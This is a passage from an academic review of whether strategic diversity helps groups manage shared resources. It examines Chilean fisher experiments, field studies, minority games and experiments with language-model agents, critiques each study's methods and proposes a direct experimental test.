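
An experiment in Chile comes much closer to measuring decision parameters. *Shifting strategies* (Hidalgo, Gelcich and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 85 small-scale fishers on the country's central coast. Under an arrangement called co-management, fishing unions there can obtain exclusive rights to an area of seabed if they follow a management plan that the state helps to enforce. Thirty of the fishers came from unions that co-manage well, 25 came from unions that do so less well, and 30 belonged to no union. The unions were rated using an index of seven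 indicators, such as compliance, catch limits and biodiversity.

The fishers played in groups of five. Union members played with others from their union, and non-members played with other non-members from nearby. In each round, every player had a quota of 100 loco, a local shellfish, and could take up to 50 more. Each extra loco earned the player who took it one loco and reduced the earnings of each of the other four by half a loco. Players earned 100 loco each if everyone kept to the quota, and 50 each if everyone took the full 50 extra.

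Players faced no penalty for exceeding the quota in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, the experimenters inspected two randomly chosen players per round, and any inspected player who had exceeded the quota lost all earnings from that round. The next table uses the game's payoffs to show what a player could expect under inspection.

| Extra loco taken by the other four | Earnings from keeping to the quota | Expected earnings from taking 50 extra |
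|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 50 | 60 |
| 200 | 0 | 30 |

Inspection therefore made compliance worthwhile only if most other members also complied. Compliance would still be worthwhile if one member always took the maximum, but if two did, the other three would earn more by exceeding the quota.

To classify the fishers, Hidalgo and colleagues converted each choice into a compliance score, from 0 for taking 50 extra to 1 for keeping to the quota. They then fitted a line for each fisher that predicts compliance from the average compliance of the other four in the previous round. The ends of the line determine the fisher's type:

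- Unconditional cooperators stay above 0.5 whatever the others do.
- Free-riders stay below 0.5 whatever the others do.
- Conditional cooperators are above 0.5 when the others comply and below it when they do not.
- Negative cooperators do the opposite of conditional cooperators.

The next table gives the share of each type before and after inspections began. The last row, calculated from these counts, is the chance that two fishers picked at random from the same category are of different types.

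| | High-performing unions | Low-performing unions | No union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | 43% → 70% | 4% → 25% | 0% → 3% |
| Conditional cooperators | 39% → 17% | 42% → 46% | 17% → 23% |
| Free-riders | 9% → 9% | 50% → 25% | 77% → 53% |
| Negative cooperators | 9% → 4% | 4% → 4% | 7% → 20% |
| Chance that two fishers differ in type | 67% → 50% | 60% → 69% | 39% → 64% |

Compliance declined in all three categories during the first ten rounds. After inspections began, only the high-performing unions maintained compliance until the end, and their mix of types became less varied. In the low-performing unions and among fishers without a union, compliance declined again and the mix of types became more varied.

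The average strategy also differed between the groups, so this does not show that variety is harmful. The successful groups had more unconditional cooperators and few free-riders, which could explain their stability even if variety had no effect. Suppose, for example, that free-riders always take 50 extra and everyone else complies. Under inspection, a fisher's four companions would then include two or more free-riders in about 4 per cent of cases in the high-performing unions, 26 per cent in the low-performing unions and 74 per cent among fishers without a union.

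Compliance can also decline without free-riders. If five conditional cooperators start at 0.8 and in each later round comply at 90 per cent of the others' previous level, compliance falls to 0.31 by the tenth round, although all five follow the same rule. Hidalgo and colleagues attribute the decline before inspections in both kinds of union to a predominance of conditional cooperators, but by their own figures conditional cooperators were not the most common type in either.

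Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that inspection worked best in the high-performing unions because it reminded fishers of a norm they already followed in daily life. These unions hold monthly meetings and impose graduated sanctions, while the low-performing unions lack mechanisms to enforce their rules. But Hidalgo and colleagues caution that cooperative people may be more likely to join well-run unions, so the experiment cannot show whether good institutions produce cooperative strategies or the reverse.

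### How well do these types measure strategy?

The slope and the starting point of a fisher's line describe how that fisher responds to others, much as S and A do in the harvesting model. Researchers could measure strategic diversity by the spread of these two numbers within each group of five, using the data that Hidalgo and colleagues have made public.

The four types are a cruder measure. A fisher whose compliance is always 0.49 counts as a free-rider and one whose compliance is always 0.51 counts as an unconditional cooperator, although they behave almost identically. Two conditional cooperators can differ much more, for example if one's compliance ranges from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0.45 to 0.55.

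The types were also unstable. Of the 77 fishers whom Hidalgo and colleagues could classify, 40 changed type when inspections began. Some of these changes may be classification errors, since each line is based on only nine rounds, but others appear to be real. In the high-performing unions, six fishers became unconditional cooperators and none stopped being one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 3 per cent of the time. In the low-performing unions, eight fishers stopped free-riding and two started, and a split at least as uneven would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. Both calculations treat the fishers as independent, although they were reacting to one another.

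In the harvesting model, by contrast, each player keeps the same decision parameters for all 1,000 steps. If people change their approach when the rules change, the spread of strategies an experimenter measures at the start may not last.

Three features of the experiment limit what it can reveal about diversity:

- Everyone played without inspections first. Some of the improvement in round 11 could therefore come from the fresh start or from experience with the game.
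- Nobody could take less than the quota. In the harvesting model, a cautious player can make up for a greedy one, but in this game any variation around full compliance reduces the group's earnings.
- Timing made no difference. Each extra loco cost the group the same amount whenever a player took it, so players could not raise their total earnings by taking turns.

The sample was also small, at 17 groups of five. Hidalgo and colleagues report dropping seven fishers because of insufficient variation in the data, but the total falls by eight. They tested whether the four types were equally common within each category, but not whether the categories differed or whether inspections changed the mix of types.

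Hidalgo Garrido's doctoral thesis, *Experimental classification and computational simulation of strategic heterogeneity* (2024), includes this study and also describes simulations that raise the share of one type from 0 to 100 per cent. These simulations are a good way to find out how many free-riders a group can tolerate, but they cannot isolate the effect of diversity, because adding free-riders makes the average strategy greedier as well as changing the spread of strategies.

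### Mixing people from different communities

Some experimenters have assigned people to groups by background or wealth instead of strategy. Gehrig, Schlüter and Hammerstein (2019), in *Sociocultural heterogeneity in a common pool resource dilemma*, combined fishers from two neighbouring villages in Zanzibar, which had distinct identities, different fishing practices and a history of conflict. On average, mixed groups extracted about as much as groups from a single village, but fishers from the two villages reacted differently to being in a mixed group.

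An average effect of zero can therefore mean either that mixing changed nobody's behaviour or that the changes cancelled out. If fishers from one village took 10 units more in mixed groups and fishers from the other took 10 units less, total extraction would stay the same, and an experimenter who recorded only the total would miss that the proceeds had become less equal.

Mixing villages also differs from raising σ because it gives people new information. A fisher who learns that two companions come from a rival village may expect less restraint from them and so harvest more. In the harvesting model, a player's parameters do not depend on who else is in the group.

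*Playing nice in the sandbox* reports laboratory work on cooperation and trust under different conditions of heterogeneity. It concludes that resource management should suit the level and type of heterogeneity among users. It also recommends testing the mechanisms further, first in experiments with real resource users and then in large randomised trials.

*Using player types to understand cooperative behaviour under economic and sociocultural heterogeneity* defines economic heterogeneity as differences in wealth or income. It notes that these differences usually reduce cooperation because they give people different interests, but can increase it through the "Olson effect", in which people with a large enough stake act for the group even if others do not. Similarly, high-ranking members made most of the effort in Gavrilets and Fortunato's model.

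Wealth is an input to the decision rule in the harvesting model, so richer and poorer players can behave differently even if they all follow the same rule. An effect of mixing them, good or bad, therefore need not come from differences in strategy.

### Why field studies disagree

Studies of real communities have not settled whether differences between users help or hurt. *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action* (2001) examined 18 groups of forest users in Nepal and found that heterogeneity did not strongly predict how much they acted collectively. It concludes that groups can overcome their differences by designing better rules, provided that the people who control the rules benefit from the effort. With only 18 groups, a correlation must be about 0.47 or stronger to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate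 effect.

Poteete and Ostrom (2004), in *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action*, give several reasons why studies of forest management disagree. Researchers mean different things by heterogeneity, so one may compare villages by wealth and another by ethnicity. Institutions can also alter the effect of heterogeneity. Two villages may have the same level of wealth inequality, but a rule that gives every household the same access to the forest may prevent conflict in one of them.

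Poteete and Ostrom also point out that the relationship may not be linear. If moderate differences help and large ones hurt, as Itao and Kaneko report for σ, a study of fairly uniform villages would find that heterogeneity helps, while a study of very mixed villages would find that it hurts. A study of the whole range that tested only for a steady rise or fall might find no effect.

These reasons concern differences that researchers can observe, such as wealth and ethnicity. Strategies are harder to observe because a person's harvest depends on circumstances as well as on the rule that person follows. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review meant to combine the literatures on commons and on experiments, found mostly laboratory studies. It concludes that researchers who study commons have paid little attention to why individuals cooperate.

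### An experiment that would test the claim directly

To test whether strategic diversity helps, an experimenter would need groups that have the same average strategy but differ in how much their members' strategies vary. The experimenter would first measure each participant's strategy in the harvesting game. For example, participants could see situations with different stocks, personal savings and group averages, and choose whether to harvest or wait in each. Their answers would show how rich each person has to be, compared with the group average, before choosing to wait.

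For a player with S = −20 and A = 17, this cut-off is 85 per cent of the group's average wealth when the stock is close to zero. The experimenter could then form groups such as these:

| Spread | Members' cut-offs (per cent of average wealth) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85, 85, 85, 85, 85 | 85 |
| Moderate | 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 | 85 |
| Wide | 65, 75, 85, 95, 105 | 85 |

Experimenters should randomly assign people with a cut-off of 85 to the three kinds of group. Comparing their earnings would then show how people with the same cut-off fare among similar and different people.

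The experiment should include at least two averages, one wasteful and one well chosen, because the model's equations suggest that diversity helps most when a group's shared rule is wasteful.

The resource must regrow, and players must be able to wait, so that both timing and restraint can affect the yield. Players should see the stock and the group's average wealth but not one another's identities. They should play long enough for roles to rotate. In the seven-step cycle, the two pairs' payoffs even out only after 14 steps, so the ten rounds that the Chilean fishers played under each set of rules would be too few. Sixty steps would allow four 14-step periods and a little time to settle.

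The experimenter could measure efficiency from the group's total catch over those steps and equity from the Gini coefficient of the members' catches.

After the first 60 steps, the experimenter could test resistance to invasion by replacing the member whose cut-off is 85 with a programmed player. The remaining four members of every group would still have an average cut-off of 85. The newcomer's greediness should differ between groups, from harvesting slightly too often to harvesting at every opportunity, because varied residents may deter one kind of newcomer and not another. The experimenter should compare the newcomer's catch with the average catch in similar groups that continue undisturbed, not with the catches of the other members of its group.

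Researchers can study people in changing groups on a much larger scale. *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* analyses about 1.5 million decisions by about 135,000 online players in groups whose members came and went. That game involved a public good, but an online harvesting game could recruit players in the same way.

A direct test would need far fewer people. If efficiency varies between similar groups with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an experimenter would need about 36 groups for each combination of average and spread to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. Testing three spreads and two averages would require 216 groups of five, or 1,080 people, not counting the undisturbed groups for the invasion test.

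Participants should answer the strategy questions again at the end, since more than half of the Chilean fishers changed type during their game. If members of a varied group became more alike as they played, the experiment would have measured the effect of initial diversity, and any benefit might disappear in a longer game.

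## Groups of learning agents, from minority games to language models

Because programs, unlike people, can be copied exactly, researchers can compare a group of identical programs with a group whose members differ in one chosen respect. Identical programs often crowd onto the same choice. Differences between members can prevent this, although in several of these studies randomness alone works as well or better.

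### How identical learners crowd together

In a minority game, an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two options, and those on the less crowded side win. Nothing regrows or runs out, so the game isolates the problem of crowding.

Suppose the skippers of eleven boats choose each morning between a north bay and a south bay, and only those in the less crowded bay have a good day, so at most five can. Each skipper keeps a score and goes north if it is positive and south if it is negative. After each day, every skipper adds 2 to their score if the north bay was less crowded and subtracts 2 if the south bay was.

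If all the scores start at 1, all eleven boats go north on the first day and leave the south bay empty. Every score then falls to −1, so all eleven go south on the second day. They keep switching bays together, and nobody ever has a good day. If the skippers tossed coins instead, an average of 4.1 of the eleven would have a good day.

Now suppose the scores start at −9, −7, −5 and so on up to 11. Six boats go north and five go south. Every score then falls by 2, which changes the choice of only one skipper, the one who started at 1. The next day five boats go north and six go south, and the same skipper then moves back. Each day five boats have a good day, which is the maximum. Ten skippers have a good day every second day, but the one who keeps moving always arrives in the crowded bay.

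### Efficiency, speed and fairness

In the full game, a strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning sides. Each player draws a few tables at random, scores each by how well it would have done, and follows the one with the best score. In the original version, all scores start at zero, but in *Diversity and Adaptation in Large Population Games*, each player starts with R points divided at random between two strategies. Diversity, written ρ, is R divided by the number of players, and it measures how strongly players prefer one of their strategies to the other at the start.

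More diversity made the numbers on the two sides more equal, because fewer players changed strategy at the same time. Wong, Lim and Gao derived the size of this effect in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*. Their formulas imply that if 1,023 players remember only the last round, 39 per cent of them keep switching strategies when R is 1, but only about 2 per cent when R is 1,023. Over a wide range, quadrupling ρ cuts the variance in the number of players on one side to about a quarter.

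Diversity helps only when players have short memories. A player who remembers m rounds needs a table with 2^m entries, and diversity stops helping once 2^m exceeds about a third of the number of players. With 1,023 players, this happens when they remember nine rounds.

Diverse players also take longer to settle. Quadrupling ρ doubles the time they need, since fewer of them adjust in each round. Suppose the scores in the example start at 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 21. All eleven boats go north on the first day, one more skipper switches to the south each day after that, and the fleet does not reach its best pattern until the sixth day. The variance results leave out this delay because they cover only the period after the players have settled. That may be one reason why they show no peak at moderate diversity like the one in the harvesting model.

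The two studies report different effects on fairness because they measure different things. *Diversity and Adaptation in Large Population Games* looks at income per round after the game has settled, and reports that diversity distributes resources more evenly. Wong and colleagues report that diversity increases the spread of wealth, which they measure as points accumulated since the start by players whose two strategies happen to be identical. These players never switch, and they all have the same average income in the settled game, so any gap between them comes from the opening rounds.

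The fleet that starts in the north shows both effects. The first skipper to leave has five good days in the first six, while the five who most prefer the north have none. After that, they all have a good day every second day, but the early gap remains. The earlier paper reports both results.

The more even income outweighs the uneven start if the game is long enough. For players who remember one round, the variance of accumulated wealth is about πρ, which gives a standard deviation of about 7 points at ρ = 16. A lasting difference in income of 0.1 points per round would produce a gap of 100 points over 1,000 rounds.

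### Language models competing for limited places

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, built a similar game with small language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. Seven agents decide in each round whether to request one of C places. Each agent's model receives a list of recent demand and predicts the next number. Software outside the model then adds up the probabilities it gave to demand of C or less. If this total is q, the agent requests a place with probability

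pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

where p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. If there are enough places, those who requested one gain a point and the rest lose one. If there are too few, the system is overloaded and the points are reversed.

Johnson compared five set-ups:

- Independent coin flips, with each agent requesting a place with probability C/7
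- Copies of one model, with dispositions that adapt by trial and error
- Different models, with every disposition fixed at 1
- Different models with adapting dispositions
- Different models with adapting dispositions, whose agents also form "tribes" with others of similar disposition

When places were scarce, the coin flips caused the fewest overloads and the learning copies caused the most. This ranking changed when there was about one place for every two agents. When there were places for more than about 60 per cent of the agents, the two set-ups with different models and adapting dispositions had almost no overloads.

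Johnson concludes that model diversity and learning each increase overload under scarcity, and that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should therefore run identical cheap software. This advice rests on the results for the coin flips, which the paper labels "identical LLMs" (large language models). But no language model makes these choices, and the probability used, C/7, depends on the capacity and the number of agents, which the other agents don't know. Identical models that learned did worst under scarcity. A mixture of learning models had fewer overloads than these did, both when places were scarce and when they were plentiful, so this comparison favours diversity.

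The change at one half may also have a simpler explanation. Average demand in the groups with tribes stayed at around three or four agents even when there were more places. The next table gives the calculated overload rate for seven independent agents who match their requests to the capacity, and for seven who request a place half the time regardless of capacity.

| Places for seven agents | Requests matched to capacity | Requests half the time |
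|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The same reversal appears between three and four places, although all seven agents in each column are identical. With a single place, Johnson's groups with tribes overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, close to the 94 per cent in the table. Much of the reversal may therefore occur because demand does not adjust to capacity. The overload rates at the bottom of the last column are low, but they do not measure unused capacity, and two or three places usually stay empty.

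With two places, tribes themselves lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points. Agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one lone agent. If each group acts as a block, its contribution to the variance of demand grows with the square of its size, which gives 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 for a single group of seven.

Johnson also reports that some agents benefit when the group fails. With one place available, tribe members who followed their models' forecasts won in 84 per cent of rounds. Nearly every round was overloaded, and the winners of an overloaded round are the agents who made no request, so most of these wins must have come from staying away rather than from using the resource.

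Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with commercial models in groups of three or four. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for coin flips. They caution that other settings also differed between these runs.

Some groups of three shared a personality set by the prompt, the text that instructs a model. With one place, overload ranged from 25 per cent when all three agents were told to be cautious to 89 per cent when all three were told to be optimistic. Coin flips matched to capacity would give 26 per cent. A uniform group can therefore do about as well as these coin flips or far worse, depending on which rule its members share. However, across all the experiments, the cautious prompt most often produced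 agents that rarely made requests, and the longest run without a place for such agents averaged 74 rounds.

### Mixing stronger and weaker models

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had eleven agents play a minority game in which winners gained a point and losers lost one. They varied how many agents used the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported payoffs, and its maximum possible value is 5.

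| Agents using the stronger model | Average payoff, stronger model | Average payoff, weaker model | Winners per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | 4.1 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | 4.2 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | 4.2 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 4.1 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | 3.8 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | 3.3 |

Copies of the stronger model tended to make the same choice, with a correlation of about 0.24 in mixed groups, while the weaker model's copies chose almost independently. A single strong agent can gain by avoiding the side that the others slightly prefer, but when several strong agents do this, they crowd the other side.

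Chong and colleagues derive the share of strong agents at which the advantage disappears. Suppose a weak agent chooses the popular side with probability ½ + ε, and a strong agent chooses the other side with probability q. The two tendencies cancel out when the strong agents' share is

2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Their estimates of ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737 give a share of 14 per cent, or between one and two agents in eleven, close to the 13 per cent they measured. The agreement is encouraging, but each row of the table comes from only two or three runs, with 50 rounds counted in each.

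Mixing strong and weak agents helped a great deal compared with a group of eleven strong agents, but hardly at all compared with eleven weak ones. The best mixtures had about as many winners as if every agent had flipped a coin. The gain seems to come from having fewer agents that herd together, since the weaker model's choices were already close to random.

In some runs, Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number that it could use or ignore. Eleven copies of the weaker model then averaged 4.3 winners per round, more than any mixed group. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that a mixture of models is necessary. The copies had the same model and instructions but different information, because each received a different number.

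### Learners with different social preferences

When the resource regrows, agents have to limit how much they take as well as avoid crowding. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) tested whether it helps if agents care about one another to different degrees. Their agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

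Each agent had a preferred balance between its own reward and the average reward of the others, expressed as an angle. At 0° an agent prefers to have all the reward itself, at 45° it prefers equal shares, and at 90° it prefers the others to have everything. The actual balance is the angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. If an agent collects ten apples and the others average five, the angle is 27°. The agent learns to maximise

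own reward − w × |preferred angle − actual angle|

where w sets how much the preference counts.

Agents from populations of 30 played in groups of five. In one game, they harvested apples from patches that regrew more slowly as they emptied and never recovered once bare. In the other, a public goods game, apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clean a polluted river. The table gives each group's total reward, followed by an equality score that is 1 when all members receive the same reward.

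| Preferred angles in the population | Harvesting game: reward, equality | Cleaning game: reward, equality |
|---|---|---|
| All 45° | 666, 0.97 | 1, 0.54 |
| Varied around 45° | 764, 0.95 | 6, 0.38 |
| Varied around 75° | 1,168, 0.76 | 1,939, 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553, 0.29 | 564, 0.41 |

In the harvesting game, the population of complete altruists had the highest reward but a very unequal distribution. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some had to eat them, and a few came to specialise in doing so. As in the harvesting model, identical players ended up in unequal roles.

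McKee and colleagues found higher median rewards in varied populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 versus 15.8 in the harvesting game and 14.4 versus 4.2 in the cleaning game. However, the uniform populations included the two extremes, 0° and 90°, while the averages of the varied ones ranged only from 15° to 75°. The most successful varied populations averaged 75°, an angle that no uniform population had, so their success could come from being altruistic but not completely so, rather than from being varied.

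Only the populations at 45° allow a comparison between varied and uniform populations with the same average angle. In the harvesting game, the varied populations earned 15 per cent more reward than the uniform ones, with about the same equality. The difference in reward is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. In the cleaning game, both kinds of population failed.

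The spread of angles within the varied populations ranged from 5.6° to 11.3°. In the harvesting game, a wider spread went with a slightly higher median reward when the average angle was high, but McKee and colleagues found no such effect in the cleaning game. The benefit of a wider spread therefore looks modest and depends on the group's average preference.

Altruistic agents succeeded in the harvesting game partly because they kept their distance. The higher an agent's angle, the further it stayed from the others, so they used separate patches. They spread their harvests over space, much as players in the harvesting model spread theirs over time.

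*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to games with several other incentive structures. Varied preferences again led agents to learn different behaviour. In some situations, an agent trained to respond to such a varied group did better with partners it had not met in training. This benefits the trained agent, but does not show that the varied group used its resource better.

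### Altruistic, selfish and mixed groups

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, placed agents in a fishery where they could starve by taking too little or ruin the stock by taking too much. Agents consumed a fixed amount each round, could give up some of their own payoff to punish others for exceeding a group limit, and voted on that limit. A group's survival time was the time until the stock collapsed or the first member starved.

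The first simulations used groups of ten agents that followed numerical rules and copied the effort, monitoring and beliefs of more successful members. In the harsh environment, where the stock grew slowly, altruistic groups lasted longest. In the rich environment, where altruists risked starving even though the stock was healthy, groups that were half altruistic and half selfish did best.

Gupta and colleagues explain that a mixed group starts with more variety, so its members have more chance of finding a good rule to copy. Copying then removes this variety. In the harvesting model, players keep their different rules throughout the game, so the benefit of diversity there is different. The comparison also doesn't include a uniform group with moderate rules, which might have avoided both starvation and collapse without searching for a better rule.

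Gupta and colleagues then replaced the rule-followers with language models. All agents in a group used the same model, but each agent's prompt included an altruistic or a selfish starting belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". In the harsh environment, altruistic beliefs helped groups of the three larger models last longer, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their beliefs. In the rich environment, mixed groups did not consistently do best, and smaller models often lasted longer with selfish beliefs.

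The choice of language model mattered more than the mixture of beliefs. In the rich environment, the choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, compared with 2 per cent for the mixture. Gupta and colleagues suggest that mixed groups lost their advantage because the language models did not copy one another's strategies directly and tended to keep their starting beliefs. With ten runs per condition, smaller effects would be hard to detect.

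Whether a uniform group preserves or exhausts a resource can depend on how scarce the resource is. In Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), *Draining the Energy Commons*, four copies of one model shared an energy reserve that refilled over time. All three models tested preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 20 per cent higher than that, all three drew the reserve down, although a calculated plan could have sustained it. Early requests ranged from 1.04 to 1.48 times the fastest rate of renewal, depending on the model. A mixed group's results might therefore fall between those of the uniform groups simply because its average demand would.

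### Different models, different prompts and different behaviour

Diversity in these experiments can mean that agents run on different models, receive different prompts or preferences, or respond differently to the same situation. Only the last corresponds directly to differences in decision parameters.

| Study | Models in a group | Prompts or settings in a group | Evidence about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
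| Wong and colleagues | Simple learners | Different initial preferences | Share of players who switch |
| Johnson | Copies or several models | Different dispositions in some set-ups | Demand and tribes |
| Mori and Johnson | Small or large commercial models | Shared or mixed personalities | Frequency and correlation of requests |
| Chong and colleagues | One or two models | Same instructions, sometimes private random numbers | Correlation of choices |
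| McKee and colleagues | Same learning method | Same or different social preferences | Restraint, distance and cleaning |
| Gupta and colleagues | One model | Altruistic, selfish or mixed beliefs | Survival and similarity of beliefs |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | One model | Same objective | Requests and level of the reserve |

Different models can behave alike. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) had 540 agents from three model families play in groups of four that drew on a shared store, then asked each agent how much it would take at ten levels of withdrawal by the others. When the game's payoffs had no lasting consequences, 92 per cent of Claude agents, 95 per cent of Nova agents and 100 per cent of Llama agents belonged to one cooperative type, which takes less when others take more. None were free-riders, although human groups usually include some.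 A team with one agent from each family would therefore most likely contain only one type of strategy.

Such a team could be easy to exploit. In the harvesting model, residents deter a greedy mutant by harvesting more, whereas these cooperative agents would leave more of the resource for it.

Downes and colleagues point out that they did not vary the agents' personas, the characters a prompt can tell a model to play. All agents in the same condition received identical prompts, so the result leaves open whether language models can form a varied group. The game also involved no real conflict over the resource, because every request was granted in full and no agent's withdrawals affected another's payoff. Agents therefore had nothing to gain by free-riding.

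Copies of one model can also behave differently under the same instructions. When Downes and colleagues gave each agent a reserve it had to keep above zero, only 51 per cent of the surviving Nova agents still belonged to the cooperative type. Another 27 per cent took more when others took more, and 22 per cent fitted no type. If the last group counts as its own type, the chance that two Nova agents differed in type rose from about 10 per cent to 62 per cent. Claude and Llama agents stayed almost uniform under the same change.

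Giving agents different prompts may change their behaviour less than expected. When Gupta and colleagues compared the beliefs of agents within each group at the end of their simulations, models from the same company had similar patterns. The choice of model made more difference than whether agents started with altruistic or selfish beliefs. In Johnson's game, however, disposition mattered more than the model's origin. One of the two models made by Meta regularly joined a tribe of models from another family whose dispositions were closer to its own.

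Even a direct measure of behaviour can mislead. Mori and Johnson calculated a group's effective diversity from the correlations between its members' requests. In a group of three, it ranges from 1, when the requests are perfectly correlated, to 3, when they are uncorrelated. The three optimists scored 2.98, although they made requests in about 90 per cent of rounds and overloaded the system almost constantly. They scored so high because correlation measures only how agents' departures from their own averages coincide, and their rare decisions to hold back fell in different rounds. Asking every agent what it would do in the same set of situations, as Downes and colleagues did, would have shown that the three were nearly alike.
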